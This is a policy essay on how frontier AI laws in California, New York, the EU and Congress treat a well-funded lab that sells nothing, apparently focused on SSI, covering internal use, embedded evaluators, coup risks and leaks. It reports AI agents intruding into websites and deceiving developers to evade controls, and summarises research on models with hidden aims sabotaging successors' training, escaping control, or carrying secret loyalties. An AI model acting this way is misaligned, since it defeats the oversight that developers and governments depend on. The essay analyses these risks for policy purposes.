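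A lab with $5 billion from investors and no customers could rent 100,000 chips. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, together they would do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach a total of 10²⁶ in 29 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, the training run would cost about $139 million. The lab would be a frontier developer from the day it started the run. But money from selling shares isn't revenue, so the lab would not be a large frontier developer even if it had raised $50 billion.

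| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developer with no revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, normally every three months | No |
| Publish basic facts about a model when releasing it | Yes | Yes, if it ever releases one |
| Publish a summary of the model's risk assessments at release | Yes | No |
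| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that most of the obligations apply only to large developers. The design of the second row seems the strangest to me, because a lab that sells nothing uses its models only internally.

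The duty to report on internal use would therefore suit such a lab best, yet it falls only on companies with large sales.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their own developer to get around its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The state keeps these reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized annual summary. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, appear to apply only to large developers.

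A lab that publishes nothing can easily avoid making false statements. Its staff could still speak up, since SB 53 protects employees who handle catastrophic risks at any frontier developer if they report a serious danger. But only large developers must give them a way to report anonymously, and anonymity would be hard to keep at a company of 50 people anyway.

Legislators added the revenue test to spare small companies. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as $100 million and said it would avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. That is sensible for most start-ups, but a company that can spend $139 million on one training run should not count as small. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions so that "large" covers "well-resourced" developers, which surely includes a lab with $8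 billion. Counting money raised or spent as well as revenue would close most of the gap.

The threshold has other odd effects. The revenue of any company that controls a lab counts towards it, so Google DeepMind is covered through Alphabet, and SSI would have become a large developer immediately if Meta had bought it. Nvidia's revenue doesn't count unless its stake gives it control. And because the test uses the previous calendar year, a lab that started selling in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by December would not count as a large developer until 2028.

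Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has trained a model big enough for any of these duties to apply. If it hasn't, it probably will soon, given its tenfold increase in compute.

### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally used a spending test that would have covered the imaginary lab. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It required large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and barred them from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's and replaced the spending test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the first version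 might have missed SSI, which has no office in New York, because it covered only models developed or used in the state.

A bill in Congress may go back to measuring labs by their spending. *The Frontier Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, defines in detail what counts as money spent on developing AI, and provides for licensed outside bodies to assess "very large frontier developers". If the bill uses spending to decide which developers are very large, having no sales would not exempt a rich lab from assessment.

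The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure. The imaginary lab would reach that amount in three days. But the duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, people's rights aren't affected, and the company doesn't provide a service that depends on it.

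A company that plans to sell in Europe must notify the European Commission before launch, within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the limit. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to assess risks during training too. A lab that doesn't plan to sell anything can do the same training without notifying anyone.

### Models that commercial labs keep to themselves

Defenders of SSI can fairly reply that companies with products also hide their strongest models for a while. Frontier AI companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, according to Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* points out that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company never meant to release.

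Selling products did not make OpenAI quick to explain those incidents, either. The United Nations and the Australian government were the first to discover that OpenAI's agents had got into their websites. In September 2026 OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian case and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Victims would presumably notice an intrusion by SSI's agents just as well, though they might find it harder to tell whose agents they were.

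Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described the general problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues. A company has a strong reason to use its best model first on its own AI research, because any gain there helps it build the next model sooner. Most rules and outside attention begin at release, so the most capable models may be the ones that outsiders watch least, even though these models often have wide access to their developers' computers.

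Stix and her co-authors worry about two outcomes. A model with hidden aims could use its access to interfere with the training of its successors or to escape its developer's control. Or the model could work as intended and give the company an enormous lead before any government notices. They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, limit which people and AI systems can use the strongest models, set up an internal oversight board and share key information with governments. A lab without products could adopt all of these measures without releasing anything.

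The reply therefore shows that secrecy is a problem across the industry, but SSI is still less visible than OpenAI. If a company releases a new model every four months and uses each one internally for six weeks beforehand, it has a stronger model than the public knows about roughly a third of the time. SSI has kept all its work hidden since it was founded. OpenAI also had to explain why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned launch. SSI could shelve several dangerous models without anyone outside hearing about it or learning from what went wrong.

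Six weeks may also become a long time in AI development. The share of Anthropic's research and development that its AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, according to a University of Cambridge paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). If AI makes research several times faster, a company could develop more than one generation of models between releases. Companies with products would then become more like SSI, because more of their development would happen without a release.

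### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators, who are meant to show outsiders what happens before a release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, the White House accord that the heads of several technology companies signed that month also called for embedded evaluators. The Cambridge paper, whose 22 authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, went further and called on policymakers to place auditors inside frontier AI companies.

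OpenAI has since started to admit evaluators, but it isn't clear how much they can see. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* in November that they were "somewhat embedded", and in December credited the company with allowing "at least some form" of the idea. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch training runs sees far more than one who gets a desk and a weekly briefing. It also matters who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

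SSI has not publicly promised to admit evaluators, and it did not sign the accord, although Nvidia did. It would be one of the easier labs to watch because it has just 50 employees. Two evaluators could get to know nearly everyone there and follow most of the research, but they would miss a great deal at OpenAI, which employs thousands. Evaluators at SSI would also learn most of its secrets, so SSI would have to trust them about as much as its own staff.

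### A few people with a sudden lead

Even a careful lab could end up with too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that seizing a country has always required help from many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do most of that work, a small group would need fewer people to cooperate.

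Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal only to him. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model that a government or army later uses. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like hacking, planning and designing weapons.

Sole use is the danger that best fits a lab like SSI. When companies release models regularly, governments and rivals can defend themselves with AI that is only a little weaker than the leader's. A lab that releases nothing and then makes a sudden leap could leave everyone else with much weaker AI and no warning. The danger depends on how far ahead the lab gets. If SSI merely caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic, its leaders would not gain much power over anyone by releasing nothing.

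A secret loyalty, by contrast, is a greater danger at a company with products, because it can do harm only if the model is used somewhere important. OpenAI has a partnership with NATO, as Mowshowitz noted in November. SSI uses its models only for its own business, so for now a secret loyalty there would have few opportunities to do harm. The large companies also have more compute, money and political influence than SSI, which would help somebody who wanted to abuse their position.

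In September 2017, when Elon Musk wanted initial control of OpenAI, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. SSI has not published its founders' voting rights or named anyone who could overrule them, so outsiders can't tell whether its own structure would allow one person that much control.

Davidson and his co-authors want companies to publish rules for how their AI behaves, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and prevent anyone, including the chief executive, from using the strongest models without supervision. SSI could do these things without selling anything. But they also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, such as different parts of a government, so that nobody has sole use of them. Such sharing is much harder to reconcile with SSI's plan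 to release nothing before superintelligence.

Abuse is easier to hide in a small lab. If ten employees know about an improper project and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 60 per cent. If 100 know, it falls to 0.6 per cent. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a chief executive with 50 hand-picked colleagues has fewer potential whistleblowers to worry about than one with 5,000.

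### Leaks and misuse

The same arithmetic favours SSI when a secret should stay secret. Suppose each person with access to a dangerous method has a one in 1,000 chance each year of passing it to a thief or a foreign government. The chance of a leak is then about 5 per cent a year if 50 people have access, and more than 99 per cent if 5,000 do. A large company can get most of this benefit by limiting access to 50 staff, though that takes discipline when thousands of their colleagues would find the method useful.

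Keeping out outside attackers, however, takes a lot of skilled people. In November 2026, Anthropic moved roughly twice as many people to safety and security work as SSI employs in total. SSI has less to guard and attracts less attention than a company with a famous chatbot, but Nvidia's investment gave spy agencies reason to think SSI might have something worth stealing.

SSI's clearest advantage is that it has no customers who could misuse its models. Nobody outside the company can ask them for help with a virus, or copy them by collecting millions of their answers, as MiniMax did with Claude. Keeping outsiders away from a model prevents this kind of misuse better than even very good filters do.

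But this protection comes from keeping the model and training method private, and SSI keeps its safety practices private too. It could publish its safety framework, the kinds of tests it runs and a record of its incidents without helping anyone build or misuse its AI. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require SSI to publish, but it could do so now on those terms.
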